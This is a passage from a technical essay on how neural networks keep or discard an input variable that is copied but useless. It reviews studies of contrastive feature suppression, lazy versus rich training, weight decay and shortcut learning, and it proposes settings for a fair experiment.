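At the higher temperature, the probe found the small digit hardly more often than in an untrained network, although both views contained it.

A modified toy world shows how a few easy bits can suppress the learning of other features. Both views contain S, and R is a 15-bit number. With 1,024 candidates, a network that doesn't use R can lower its loss by about 1 bit by learning S. Once it uses R, the chance that any of the other 1,023 candidates has the same value is only about 3%. The remaining loss is about 0.03 bits, and learning S can remove only half of that, so the benefit falls from 1 bit to less than 0.02. More candidates would help, but Chen and colleagues point out that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of easy bits. Thirty bits would require more than a billion candidates. In the basic toy world, R has only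 one bit, so it can't suppress anything in this way.

Better optimisation would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised case with independent, uniformly distributed features and an unlimited number of candidates. They proved that, for any given feature, an encoder that preserves it and an encoder that suppresses it can both reach the lowest possible loss. They also trained seven encoders on photographs covered with copies of a digit. Lower loss was associated with fewer errors on the digit and more on the object.

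Suppression is more severe in some contrastive methods than in others. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, stacked a CIFAR-10 picture and a handwritten digit as separate channels of one image. After SimCLR, a linear probe identified the picture's category 10% of the time, no better than guessing, and the digit 99% of the time. After MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, the figures were 77% and 98%. Suppression therefore depends partly on how the method is built, and an experimenter who tried only SimCLR might wrongly attribute it to the objective alone.

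### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to change the *augmentations*, the random alterations that turn an item into two views. If an augmentation destroys the easy feature often enough, the network can't rely on it. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, trained a second network to produce augmentations that made the matching as hard as possible. They tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures overlaid with four copies of a digit:

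| Training images and augmentations | Object accuracy | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures, standard augmentations | 86.2% | – |
| Plain pictures, learned augmentations | 84.5% | – |
| With digits, standard augmentations | 58.8% | 86.7% |
| With digits, learned augmentations | 69.3% | 94.3% |

The network learned the digits better with the learned augmentations, even though these often scribbled over the digits. But the learned augmentations recovered less than half of the lost object accuracy, and they did slightly worse than the standard ones on plain pictures. When Tamkin and colleagues overlaid letters instead of digits, object accuracy was also lower with the learned augmentations (71.9%) than with the standard ones (74.8%).

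Changing the temperature takes less computation, but Robinson and colleagues found that it mostly improved the learning of one feature while worsening that of another. They proposed altering the network's outputs during training to weaken whichever features it was using to tell the candidates apart. On a synthetic dataset, this improved the learning of colour, shape and texture together, with almost no extra computation. The gain on a 100-category subset of ImageNet was small, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

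Another approach is to train in stages. Zhang and colleagues grouped the images by the features the network had already learned, then trained a new encoder to distinguish images within the same group. They joined the outputs of all the encoders, so nothing learned earlier was lost. Each stage requires a complete training run, and the groups soon become too small to fill a batch. With 50,000 images, 256 to a batch and ten groups per stage, only two rounds of grouping are possible.

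A reconstruction term is a more direct way to keep private information. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) combined the contrastive loss with a task of filling in missing parts of the image. Wang and colleagues added reconstruction of the whole input. For SimCLR trained on STL-10, a collection of small photographs, this raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 94.7%, but on STL-10 only from 78.7% to 79.2%. Making the reconstruction term too large reduced accuracy, probably because the representation then held more noise. In the toy world, reconstructing view A means keeping all 6 of its bits to preserve one. Zhang and colleagues also consider reconstruction too computationally demanding for very large models.

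Liang and colleagues' method, FactorCL, has separate terms for shared and private information. On their synthetic data, it kept about 7 bits of the private vector instead of 4, and about 10 bits of the shared vector instead of 12. But the representations meant for private information still held more than 9 bits of the shared vector. On videos labelled for sarcasm, FactorCL trained without labels reached 55.8%, against 53.5% for SimCLR.

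FactorCL also needs an augmentation that preserves what is relevant to the later task and changes everything else, an assumption that *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* calls impractical. Newer methods still partly rely on it. *SynCo* (2026) and *InfMasking* (2026) build on CoMM, which compares two augmented versions of the complete set of sources. Private information can then count as shared, because both versions contain it, but only if the augmentations leave the task-relevant part intact. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) learns separate shared and private representations, and notes that the private ones get their training signal from augmentations.

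The toy world shows why this dependence is hard to avoid. Without the label, S and $N_1$ are indistinguishable, because swapping them in every input would leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. An objective that depends only on the inputs therefore cannot favour S over $N_1$. A method must keep both, lose both, keep one by chance, or rely on an augmentation written by someone who knows which one matters.

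With more than two sources, a variable may be shared by some of them and not others. *Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Data* (2026) criticises existing methods because they either divide information only into shared and private or handle partial sharing by rules of thumb. Noise also makes the division between shared and private information less clear. If each copy of R sometimes flips, keeping everything that view A reveals about R means keeping how many of A's copies agree, which depends on A's private noise. *Aligned, yet distinct* describes the resulting trade-off between preserving shared information and keeping private information out.

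### Redrawing the copied variable

The accounts also disagree when an augmentation keeps S but redraws R and all the noise. The two views, the input and its augmented partner, then share only S. R still appears in every observable of each view but is useless for matching them, so the redundancy account predicts that the network will keep R, while the sufficiency account predicts that it will discard R.

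Tian and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. Each of their videos showed a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. They trained a network to match earlier frames with a later image that had either the same digit, the same digit position or the same background, and they chose the other two at random. The background filled the frame, so it is the nearest thing to a copied latent:

| What the views shared | Errors on background category | Errors on digit | Error in position (pixels) |
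|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 51.7% | 88.6% | 16.1 |
| Digit | 88.6% | 16.8% | 13.6 |
| Position | 87.6% | 57.9% | 3.95 |
| All three | 56.3% | 88.8% | 16.2 |

Random guessing among ten categories gives a 90% error rate. When the views did not share the background, a linear probe could barely identify the background's category, even though the background covered most of the image. This favours the sufficiency account. The last row shows suppression again, since the digit was almost unreadable even though the views shared it.

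There are two reasons for caution. First, the background category was hard to learn even with labels, with 45.3% errors, and the comparison has no untrained baseline. Second, contrastive training penalises a variable that differs between partners. If a network's output gives R and S equal weight, two partners with the same S and different R have a cosine similarity of 0, compared with 1 if the output contained only S. Training therefore gives an incentive to remove R, an incentive that the minimality assumption does not require.

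Kakati got a conflicting result with I-JEPA. Redrawing the shapes between the two views raised the median probe score for shape, and five of the six seeds scored higher than when the views shared the shapes. The cause is unknown. Training on a label gives a cleaner test, because the classification loss neither rewards nor penalises R.

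## Training on the label: what happens to the copied variable

When a network with one linear hidden layer learns to report the dot, gradient descent leaves R about as strong as the random starting weights made it. We can work this out by hand, and the result fits neither account very well. Whether R looks prominent or negligible after training depends mostly on how much S has grown.

### The gradient in a linear network

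Take the world of ten coin flips, with each digit coded as −1 or 1. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of the 17 digits, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The eight copies of R always agree, so only the sum of a unit's weights on them matters. For unit $j$, call this sum $r_j$, the weight on the S digit $s_j$, and the weight on noise digit $k$ $n_{jk}$. Then

$$h_j = r_j R + s_j S + \sum_k n_{jk} N_k, \qquad \hat y = \sum_j a_j h_j$$

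where the $a_j$ are the output weights. Squared error keeps the calculation short. With unlimited data the latents are exactly uncorrelated, so the loss splits into separate terms:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}(\hat y - S)^2 = \tfrac12\Big[(1 - a\cdot s)^2 + (a\cdot r)^2 + \sum_k (a\cdot n_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $a$, $s$, $r$ and $n_k$ are lists with one entry per hidden unit. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights in proportion to

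$$\text{from the S digit: } (1 - a\cdot s)\,a_j \qquad\qquad \text{from each copy of R: } -(a\cdot r)\,a_j$$

The weights on S grow until $a\cdot s = 1$. The weights on R change only if R affects the output. If the output weights start at zero, R has no effect at first, so the gradient towards R is exactly zero. R later affects the output slightly because $r$ and $s$ overlap by chance, and training then removes this effect.

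The network can stop the leak without losing R. The condition $a\cdot r = 0$ only requires $r$ to be perpendicular to $a$. With 100 hidden units, a random $r$ has on average 1% of its squared length along any given direction, so training removes only about 1% of R's variance from the hidden layer.

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) did a similar calculation in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* for a network that receives the sines and cosines of two angles. The label was correlated with the sines but not with the cosines. The weights from the cosines had zero gradient, so they would end up near zero only if they started there.

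A narrow layer leaves less room for R. With one hidden unit, $a\cdot r = 0$ forces $r$ to be zero, so R disappears from the layer. With two units, one direction remains perpendicular to $a$, but R shares it with all eight noise bits, and a linear probe identifies R about 75% of the time on average. With ten units, each latent can have its own direction, and a linear probe can recover R perfectly however weak its signal is.

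The next table uses variance to show how the strength of R changes in a wide linear layer, because probe accuracy can't show this. It gives the variance due to each latent, summed over 100 hidden units. The output weights start at zero. In the first row, each first-layer weight has a starting variance of 1/17, a common choice for 17 inputs. In the second, the first-layer weights start 100 times smaller.

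| Starting weights | R before | S before | R after | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47 | 5.9 | 47 | 6.0 |
| 100 times smaller | 0.0047 | 0.0006 | 0.0047 | 1.0 |

Both networks solve the task and give the same output, and training barely changed R in either. R still accounts for about eight times as much variance as S in the first network, but only about 0.5% as much as S in the second. Someone who examined only one network might wrongly conclude that it had learned to represent the copied latent, if they saw the first, or that training had discarded it, if they saw the second.

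### Lazy and rich training

The first row shows *lazy training*, in which the hidden features barely change and most of the learning happens in the output weights, and the second shows *rich training*, in which they change a great deal. The first-layer weights change by less than 1% of their original overall size in the lazy network and by about ten times their original overall size in the rich one. A network with large starting weights already has plenty of S in its hidden layer, so it only needs to learn to read it out. With tiny starting weights, S has to grow, and training doesn't make R grow to match.

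Most networks aren't linear, but part of the argument carries over. Suppose the hidden units are ReLUs with no biases. If we flip every digit of the input, each active unit becomes inactive and vice versa, while the product RS stays the same. RS therefore has the same average over the inputs that activate a unit as over those that don't. Its overall average is zero, so both of these averages are zero, and the first gradient towards R vanishes as before.

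This symmetry fails when the network has biases. Training pushes a unit that is active only when R and S are both 1 as strongly towards R as towards S. Biases that start at zero soon become nonzero, so a ReLU network could strengthen R for a while even though R is useless. This is a gap in the case against the redundancy account, and only an experiment can show how much it matters.

The closest theoretical study of the nonlinear case is *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, by Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020). They trained a layer of 10,000 ReLU units on random points whose label depended on a single coordinate, negative inside a stripe and positive outside it. They multiplied the network's output by a factor α. A very small α makes training rich, because the weights have to grow a lot to produce an output of normal size, while a large α makes it lazy.

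In rich training, the weights on the informative coordinate became larger than those on the uninformative ones by a factor that grew as $\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the number of training examples. A finite-data version of the calculation above explains this. Each weight changes according to the average of label times input over the examples that activate its unit. For an uninformative coordinate, after the early transients, this average is sampling error of about $1/\sqrt p$. All the weights grow exponentially at the same rate, but the uninformative ones are smaller by this factor, so with 10,000 examples the ratio is of order 100. The uninformative weights don't shrink to zero and may grow.

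To check that compression made rich training better, Paccolat and colleagues shrank the uninformative coordinates by hand and then trained lazily. The results closely matched those of rich training on the original data. In ten dimensions, their theory predicts that ten times as many examples will divide the test error by about 2.3 in lazy training and 4.8 in rich training.

Other experiments also found that networks retain less irrelevant information when their starting weights are small. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, review work in which a network was shown blobs that varied in horizontal and vertical position, with a cue that made only one of the two relevant. With large starting weights, the hidden layer reproduced the full grid of positions, but with small ones it squeezed together positions that differed only along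 the irrelevant dimension. Brandon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units and found that those with small starting weights ignored the irrelevant inputs, while those with large ones randomly projected every input into the hidden layer.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of two-layer linear networks exactly and found that the relative size of the two layers' starting weights matters, as well as their overall size. A layer that starts with large weights keeps a general-purpose representation, while one that starts with small weights takes on the structure of the task. So R is more likely to stay prominent if the first layer starts large, even when the second starts small. However, their exact solutions assume a hidden layer as narrow as the smaller of the input and the output, so a dot detector would have only one hidden unit.

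Task accuracy also doesn't show whether training was lazy or rich. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier across the full range from lazy to rich, and test accuracy rose throughout. They also argue that "rich" covers several kinds of learning, with distinct stages and strategies. Two rich networks might therefore treat R differently, which is a reason to measure R directly instead of inferring what happened to it from how far the weights moved.

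### What weight decay adds

Weight decay gradually shrinks any weights that the loss doesn't maintain, which here include most of $r$. It doesn't eliminate $s$, because shrinking $s$ too far would increase the loss. With a decay coefficient λ on both layers, the linear network settles at $a\cdot s = 1-\lambda$, so a coefficient of 0.0005 reduces the output by only 0.05%.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a general version for two-layer linear networks. It sorts input directions into relevant ones, irrelevant ones that occur in the data, and ones that never occur. The toy world has one relevant direction (S), nine irrelevant ones (R and the eight noise bits), and seven that never occur, because the copies of R are always equal. Many of the lowest-error networks represent irrelevant directions in their hidden layer, but those with the smallest total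 squared weight represent none.

Their paper also considers which other pressures would favour a lean representation. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input don't, since those two depend only on the function from input to output. If we add a little noise to each output weight, the expected loss rises in proportion to the squared activity of the hidden layer. R supplies nearly half of that squared activity in the network with standard starting weights, so removing R would cut the rise in loss by nearly half.

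Ordinary accuracy constrains the hidden layer so little that Braun and colleagues could rearrange the activations of a trained digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. In other tests on nonlinear digit classifiers, adding redundant hidden units left the output unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Duplicated units did less harm than units that fed nothing to the output, because the noise partly averaged out. These results support the linear theory, but the extra units were added by hand, so we can't infer from them what training would have produced.

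*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) studies nonlinear networks trained on Gaussian inputs, where the label depends on only a few directions. It proves that the first-layer weights converge to those directions when training includes weight decay. In an experiment with the same setup but no weight decay, the weights did not converge.

In *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) prove that training with weight decay makes the last-layer activations for examples of the same class nearly identical in deep networks with a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end. In a dot detector of this kind, a reddish image and a bluish image would have almost the same last-layer activations as long as both had a dot. This supports the sufficiency account for the last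 layer, though the small remaining differences could still carry a faint trace of R.

So the minimality assumption is fairly safe for a network trained long enough with weight decay. Without weight decay, the linear calculation gives no reason to expect R to disappear from a wide layer. It also gives no reason to expect R to become easier to read than it was before training, as the redundancy account predicts it will.

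### Networks trained to ignore a variable

Sevetlidis tested trained networks on the earlier example in which a fair coin D determines which label is more likely and a number L from 1 to 5 determines how much more likely. The networks saw a noisy list of numbers with a strong trace of D and weaker traces of L. Some had to output the more likely label, which makes D the Bayes quotient and L unnecessary. Others had to output the probability, which requires L as well. The table shows how often a probe read each variable correctly, averaged over 30 seeds:

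| Network | D (chance 0.5) | L (chance 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, trained on the likelier label | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Wide, trained on the likelier label | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Narrow, trained on the probability | 0.999 | 0.276 |
| Wide, trained on the probability | 1.000 | 0.476 |
| Wide, untrained | 0.860 | 0.347 |

Probe accuracy for L fell to chance in the narrow classifier. The wide one kept about three quarters of the untrained network's above-chance accuracy. This roughly matches the linear calculation, which suggests that a wide layer keeps most of the information it starts with about an unneeded variable, while a narrow layer has little room for it.

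But there was no untrained narrow network for comparison, so we don't know how much of L the narrow classifier held before training. The third row is another reason for caution, because that network needed L and yet the probe identified it only 27.6% of the time. A likely reason is that a higher L raises the probability when D is heads and lowers it when D is tails, so a network that stores only the final probability has mixed the two variables. A probe that had to identify D and L together succeeded 47.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A low score for one variable may therefore mean that the network has combined it with another.

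Sevetlidis also ran a version on photographs of 277 species in 40 families from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. Each network was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to name either the family or the species, with a final representation of 64 or 512 numbers. The last column gives the probe's accuracy when choosing only among species in the correct family, where random guessing would score 0.144.

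| Training | Family | Species | Species within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.746 | 0.462 | – |
| Family, 64 numbers | 0.823 | 0.315 | 0.366 |
| Family, 512 numbers | 0.789 | 0.429 | 0.498 |
| Species, 64 numbers | 0.769 | 0.515 | – |
| Species, 512 numbers | 0.781 | 0.542 | 0.625 |

Learning to name families reduced species accuracy from 0.462 to 0.429 in the wide representation and to 0.315 in the narrow one. The narrow representation's 64 numbers were enough for 0.515 when the network was learning species, so lack of space can't fully explain the drop. The narrow layer and the coarse label together removed much of the detail, but the network could still distinguish species in the same family far better than chance.

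Unlike R, though, species is not useless, since knowing the species also tells you the family. The last column comes closer to measuring the useless part of the species information. The starting point also differs from the toy world. ImageNet training had already built features that distinguish species, whereas a network trained from scratch on the dot starts with only a random projection of R.

### The earlier result on shape, texture and colour

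Hermann and Lampinen found partial loss in 2020, in networks trained from scratch. Besides the letter images described earlier, they made pictures in which each object had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, all chosen independently. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these features and then probed the upper layers for all three.

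Training made the feature in the label easier to read, unless it was already at the maximum. The other two features became harder to read but stayed above chance. They were easiest to read in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and became progressively harder to read in the fully connected layers after it. The untrained network had the same pattern, so we have to compare the same layer before and after training to separate the effect of learning from the effect of depth.

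This is more loss than the linear calculation predicts for a wide layer. Possible causes are the networks' depth and nonlinearity, the use of some weight decay in training, and the small size of AlexNet's fully connected layers, which had only 29 units each. A probe can also do worse because a feature is harder to separate from the others, even if no information has been lost. Still, the result counts against the redundancy account's prediction that decoding would be easier, at least for features like these.

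The earlier finding that networks prefer the more readable of two equally predictive features came from a version of these pictures where the two features always went together. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly. A network may therefore not keep a feature that is relevant to the label if an easier one can replace it.

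S has no such rival in the toy world as long as R is independent of the label. Hermann and Lampinen showed what could go wrong otherwise by training a small network on strings of 32 binary digits. They made a hard feature match the label 90% of the time and varied how often an easy one did. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. R is easier to learn than S, so an accidental link between R and the label could do more harm than you would expect from its size.

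The closest available measurement for irrelevant digits in a string comes from the same network. Even when a group of digits had no connection to the label, a probe on the last hidden layer could recover the value of one of them with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. More complicated combinations of irrelevant digits were hard to recover. This suggests that R would survive better in the basic world, where it is simple to read, than in the coded version, where no single digit reveals it.

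### What carries over to the toy world

The gradient calculation applies exactly to a linear network, as does Braun and colleagues' theorem about the smallest weights. Based on the experiments with trained networks, a narrow layer will probably lose more of R than a wide one, and R will probably remain at least partly readable in a wide layer trained without much weight decay. How readable it will be is much harder to predict, because none of these studies deliberately copied an irrelevant variable across the input.

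The difference could matter a good deal, because the unneeded variable in both experiments was easier to overwhelm than R would be. L left only a weak trace in the input of Sevetlidis's networks, and each irrelevant coordinate in the stripe experiment had the same variance as the relevant one, whereas R starts with eight times the variance of S. Copying could also make a network respond more strongly to a chance correlation between R and the label in the training data, because the correlation would reach each hidden unit through eight digits at once.

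The letter images are the closest case to a copied variable, and the partial loss of the small letter is mild evidence that copying doesn't fully protect a useless variable. Without a single-copy version for comparison, we can't tell whether copying gave any protection.

### Settings for a fair run

An experimenter could get almost any answer by choosing the settings after seeing the result. A one-unit layer would make R disappear, and a very wide layer with large starting weights would preserve it. The main run should avoid both extremes and leave the network free to keep R or drop it. These settings are a reasonable starting point for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

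| Setting | Main run | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 256 | 2, 16 |
| Starting weights, both layers | 0.01 times standard | 0.1 times, standard |
| Weight decay | None | 0.0001, 0.001 |
| Training length | 10 times the steps needed to bring the loss below 0.01 bits | With decay, at least 5/(learning rate × decay) steps |
| Seeds | 30 | – |

A layer of 256 units has enough room for every latent, even with four noise bits per observable, so the network doesn't have to drop R. Small starting weights put the main run in the rich regime, where R doesn't dominate the hidden layer just because the first layer started large. They delay learning only slightly because S grows exponentially. In the linear network, making the starting weights in both layers ten times smaller adds only about 230 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

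The experimenter should report how far the first-layer weights moved as well as the starting scale, because different papers define the scale in opposite ways. Paccolat and colleagues used a scale of $10^{-6}$ to get rich training, whereas a richness parameter of $10^{-5}$ gives lazy training in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025).

The main run has no weight decay because decay would remove R from a linear network whether or not the redundancy account is correct. Runs with decay are still worth doing because if R stayed strong after long training, something must be actively maintaining it. That would be much better evidence for the redundancy account than finding R without decay. These runs must be long enough for the decay to act. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.001, the minimum in the table is 50,000 steps, after which a weight that receives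 no gradient has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting size.

Hermann and Lampinen stopped at the best validation accuracy, which could end a run before R has finished fading. It is better to save the network at regular intervals and measure R in each copy. Plain gradient descent is also safer than Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. A weight on R may have a gradient close to zero, and Adam could turn a tiny accidental gradient into a normal-sized step.

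Running thirty seeds is practical because these networks take little compute to train. The photograph experiment had only five, and its significance test flipped the signs of the five differences between paired runs. There are only 32 ways to do this, so even a perfectly consistent effect gives a p-value of about 0.03. The runs labelled with S and those labelled with R should also use the same 30 sets of starting weights, so that the networks in each pair differ only in what they were trained to report.

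## How the number of copies changes what is learned

One way to test the redundancy account is to add copies of R and check whether trained networks keep more of it. But each copy also makes R *louder*, meaning that R contributes more to the total strength of the input. If networks keep R with 64 copies and lose it with one, the reason may be loudness rather than redundancy.

We can see how large this problem is by giving the world $n$ observables instead of eight. The input then has $n$ copies of R, $n$ noise digits and one digit for S, all coded as −1 or 1.

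### Two square roots

Before training, a hidden unit has independent random weights of typical size σ. Its signal from S depends on one weight, so that signal also has typical size σ. Its signal from R depends on the sum of $n$ weights, one for each copy, which has variance $n\sigma^2$ and typical size $\sqrt n\,\sigma$. R is therefore $\sqrt n$ times as strong as S in the untrained hidden layer, or about 2.8 times for eight copies and 8 times for 64.

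Training can widen the gap. A useless R receives almost no gradient when data are unlimited, but in a training set of $m$ random examples R and the label have a chance correlation $c$ of about $1/\sqrt m$. At the start of training, gradient descent changes the weights of a linear hidden unit in proportion to

$$\text{S digit: } a_j \qquad\qquad \text{each copy of R: } c\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's output weight. The $n$ changes for R together have length $\sqrt n\,|c|\,|a_j|$, so relative to S the gradient towards R is about

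$$\sqrt n\,|c| \approx \sqrt{n/m}$$

For 64 copies and 256 examples, the gradient for R is 0.5 times the gradient for S. The loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared gradient, so R contributes a quarter as much as S to the early improvement.

The effect on the hidden layer is bigger because all $n$ changes add up in the unit's signal from R. That signal changes by $nc\,a_j$, which is 64/16 = 4 times the change in the unit's signal from S. The 64 noise digits have chance correlations of the same size, but their changes don't add up this way because the digits vary independently. R therefore contributes 16 times as much as S to the variance that this first step adds to the hidden layer, while all the noise digits together contribute a quarter as much as S.

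In a linear network with this many examples, the effect on the output is temporary. S predicts every label, so R doesn't help once the network has learned S. But anyone who measured the hidden layer early in training would find a lot of R and could easily attribute it to the copying.

Balancing the four combinations of R and S in the training set makes the correlation $c$ exactly zero, but it is usually nonzero in a random batch. In a batch of 64 examples, its size is typically 1/8. With 64 copies, the gradient towards R is then about as large as the gradient towards S, and the sign of the gradient towards R changes from batch to batch. Computing each step from the whole training set avoids this.

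### Copying and magnitude as one quantity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran the most systematic experiments on loudness in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Availability depends partly on *amplification*, which covers both repeating a feature and increasing its range. In the toy world, $n$ copies of R are R multiplied by a vector of $n$ ones, which has Euclidean length $\sqrt n$, so 64 copies correspond to an amplification of 8.

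The data had two latents, a *core* feature and a *shortcut* feature, each a random number. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut's matched it more than 50% and at most 90% of the time. Each input was the sum of the two latents, each multiplied by its amplification and by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each network learned from 3,200 examples and was then tested on a 30 × 30 grid of latent values to see which feature decided its answers. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little. *Shortcut bias* was therefore defined as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

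When the features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias. The bias was small in networks with linear hidden units and much larger in those with ReLU or tanh units.

Some of these amplifications were extreme. The experiment on depth used a ratio of 64, which would take 4,096 copies to reproduce in the toy world.

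Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two latents, and varied the circle's area. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. At four times the base size, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. In photographs of birds pasted onto landscapes, removing patches of the background made networks rely more on the bird. Removing patches is close to deleting copies of R, but it also makes the background less visually prominent.

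Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, found that ResNet-18 favours whichever feature covers more pixels. The order of preference reversed when they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features. When they controlled for size, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture.

Wolff and Wolff also re-examined the well-known finding that networks trained on ImageNet classify by texture rather than shape. The test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the texture filled the whole picture. When networks chose one of these two objects, they chose the one matching the shape 21.4% of the time. This figure rose to 66.3% when Wolff and Wolff removed the texture outside the object, and to 87.7% when they also halved the object's size. Texture in the original pictures is much like a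 copied latent, and a good part of its apparent advantage came from the area it covered.

These experiments don't show what would happen to R, because the louder feature in all these training sets predicted the label to some extent and R predicts nothing. The experiments also measured which feature determined a network's answers, but a hidden layer can hold a variable that never affects the answer.

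### Why a loud feature comes first, and why R is different

The theory behind these results uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network with lazy training, the kernel stays fixed. The output then splits into separate patterns, the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, and the network learns each at its own speed. For an eigenfunction $v_i$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, a learning rate η and an output that starts at zero, the amount learned by time $t$ is

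$$\langle v_i, f_t\rangle = \big(1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big)\,\langle v_i, Y\rangle$$

The eigenvalue sets the speed, and the overlap between the pattern and the label, $\langle v_i, Y\rangle$, sets how much there is to learn.

For a linear network in the toy world, R is the top eigenfunction, with eigenvalue $n$, while S and the noise digits each have eigenvalue 1. So the network would learn R $n$ times as fast as S if the label overlapped with R at all. In the basic world that overlap is zero, so the network's output never comes to depend on R, however many copies there are.

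Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to explain why nonlinear networks are biased. They give latent $i$ a loudness $a_i$ and an average value of $+\mu_i$ or $-\mu_i$, depending on the label, so a larger $\mu_i$ means a more predictive latent. Then they ask how much the learned function changes when one latent becomes slightly louder. In a linear network, both latents have the same influence. In a ReLU network, the difference between their influences is proportional to

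$$(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)$$

The latent with the larger product of loudness and predictive strength has more influence. If both are equally predictive, this is the louder one, but a sufficiently loud latent can also outweigh a more predictive one.

This argument establishes the direction of the bias but does little to determine its size. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, and the proof assumes a small spread within each class and an approximate kernel. The argument also gives R no advantage. If $\mu_1 = 0$, the whole expression is zero for any loudness.

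Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) extend this line of work to clustered data in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. In their linear theory, a feature has a large eigenvalue mainly because most of the training examples carry it, but the eigenvalue also grows with the size of the feature within each example. Only the second effect applies to R, since every image has a tint and each colour appears in half the images. They also put a patch in the corner of handwritten digits, mostly those from 0 to 4, and enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. As the patch grew, the label it gave became more closely aligned with the top eigenfunctions of a ReLU network.

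Lim and colleagues point out that a very large feature ends up with a smaller weight in the trained network, so its eigenvalue may be a poor guide to its final influence. In their formula, however, the weight multiplied by the feature's size still increases with size, so larger features contribute more to the output.

*Loudness* can also mean a variable's share of the raw variance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that colour makes up 25% of the variance in a set of coloured digits, and that networks learn such high-variance features early. R has a larger share, 47%, in the world of ten coin flips.

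### Raising the correlation from zero

The experimenter can connect the basic world to the shortcut studies by letting R match the label slightly more than half the time. If R matches it with probability $p$, the correlation is $c = 2p - 1$, and the initial gradient towards R is $\sqrt n\,c$ times the gradient towards S:

| R matches the label | Gradient towards R relative to S, 64 copies | Copies needed for equal gradients |
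|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None are enough |
| 51% | 0.16 | 2,500 |
| 55% | 0.8 | 100 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 25 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 |

With 64 copies, matching the label 60% of the time is enough for R to dominate the first steps of training, even though S predicts the label perfectly. So even a weak correlation between R and the label can dominate early training when R is copied many times.

A network that relies heavily on R early in training may not still use it at the end. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that linear regression without a penalty on the weights does not, on average, rely on a feature that merely correlates with the true cause of the label. With a penalty, it does rely on that feature, because spreading weight over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one.

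For the toy world, with unlimited data and a penalty of λ times the squared weights, the coefficient of R in the output is

$$\frac{\lambda n c}{(1+\lambda)(n+\lambda) - nc^2}$$

With λ = 1 and a 60% match, the coefficient of the copied variable is 0.05 with one copy and 0.10 with 64, while the coefficient of S is about 0.49 either way. Going from one copy to 64 therefore doubles the network's reliance on the copied variable, but further copies add almost nothing. At $c = 0$, the copied variable's coefficient is zero for every $n$ and every λ.

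Bombari and Mondelli also found that the penalty giving the best test performance lies in a range where reliance on the correlated feature still increases with the penalty. Tuning weight decay for accuracy could therefore make the network rely more on R if the data contain any such correlation.

Nonlinear networks can retain a shortcut for longer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analysed a two-layer ReLU network trained on data whose label depended on whether two binary inputs differed. A third input usually matched the label. This is like the toy world with S coded and R plain, but with only one copy of R. The network learned the third input first, and exponentially fast. When the match was nearly perfect, that input suppressed the learning of the real rule. At the end of training, the network was wrong on almost every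 example where the third input conflicted with the rule, even with enough data to learn the rule on its own.

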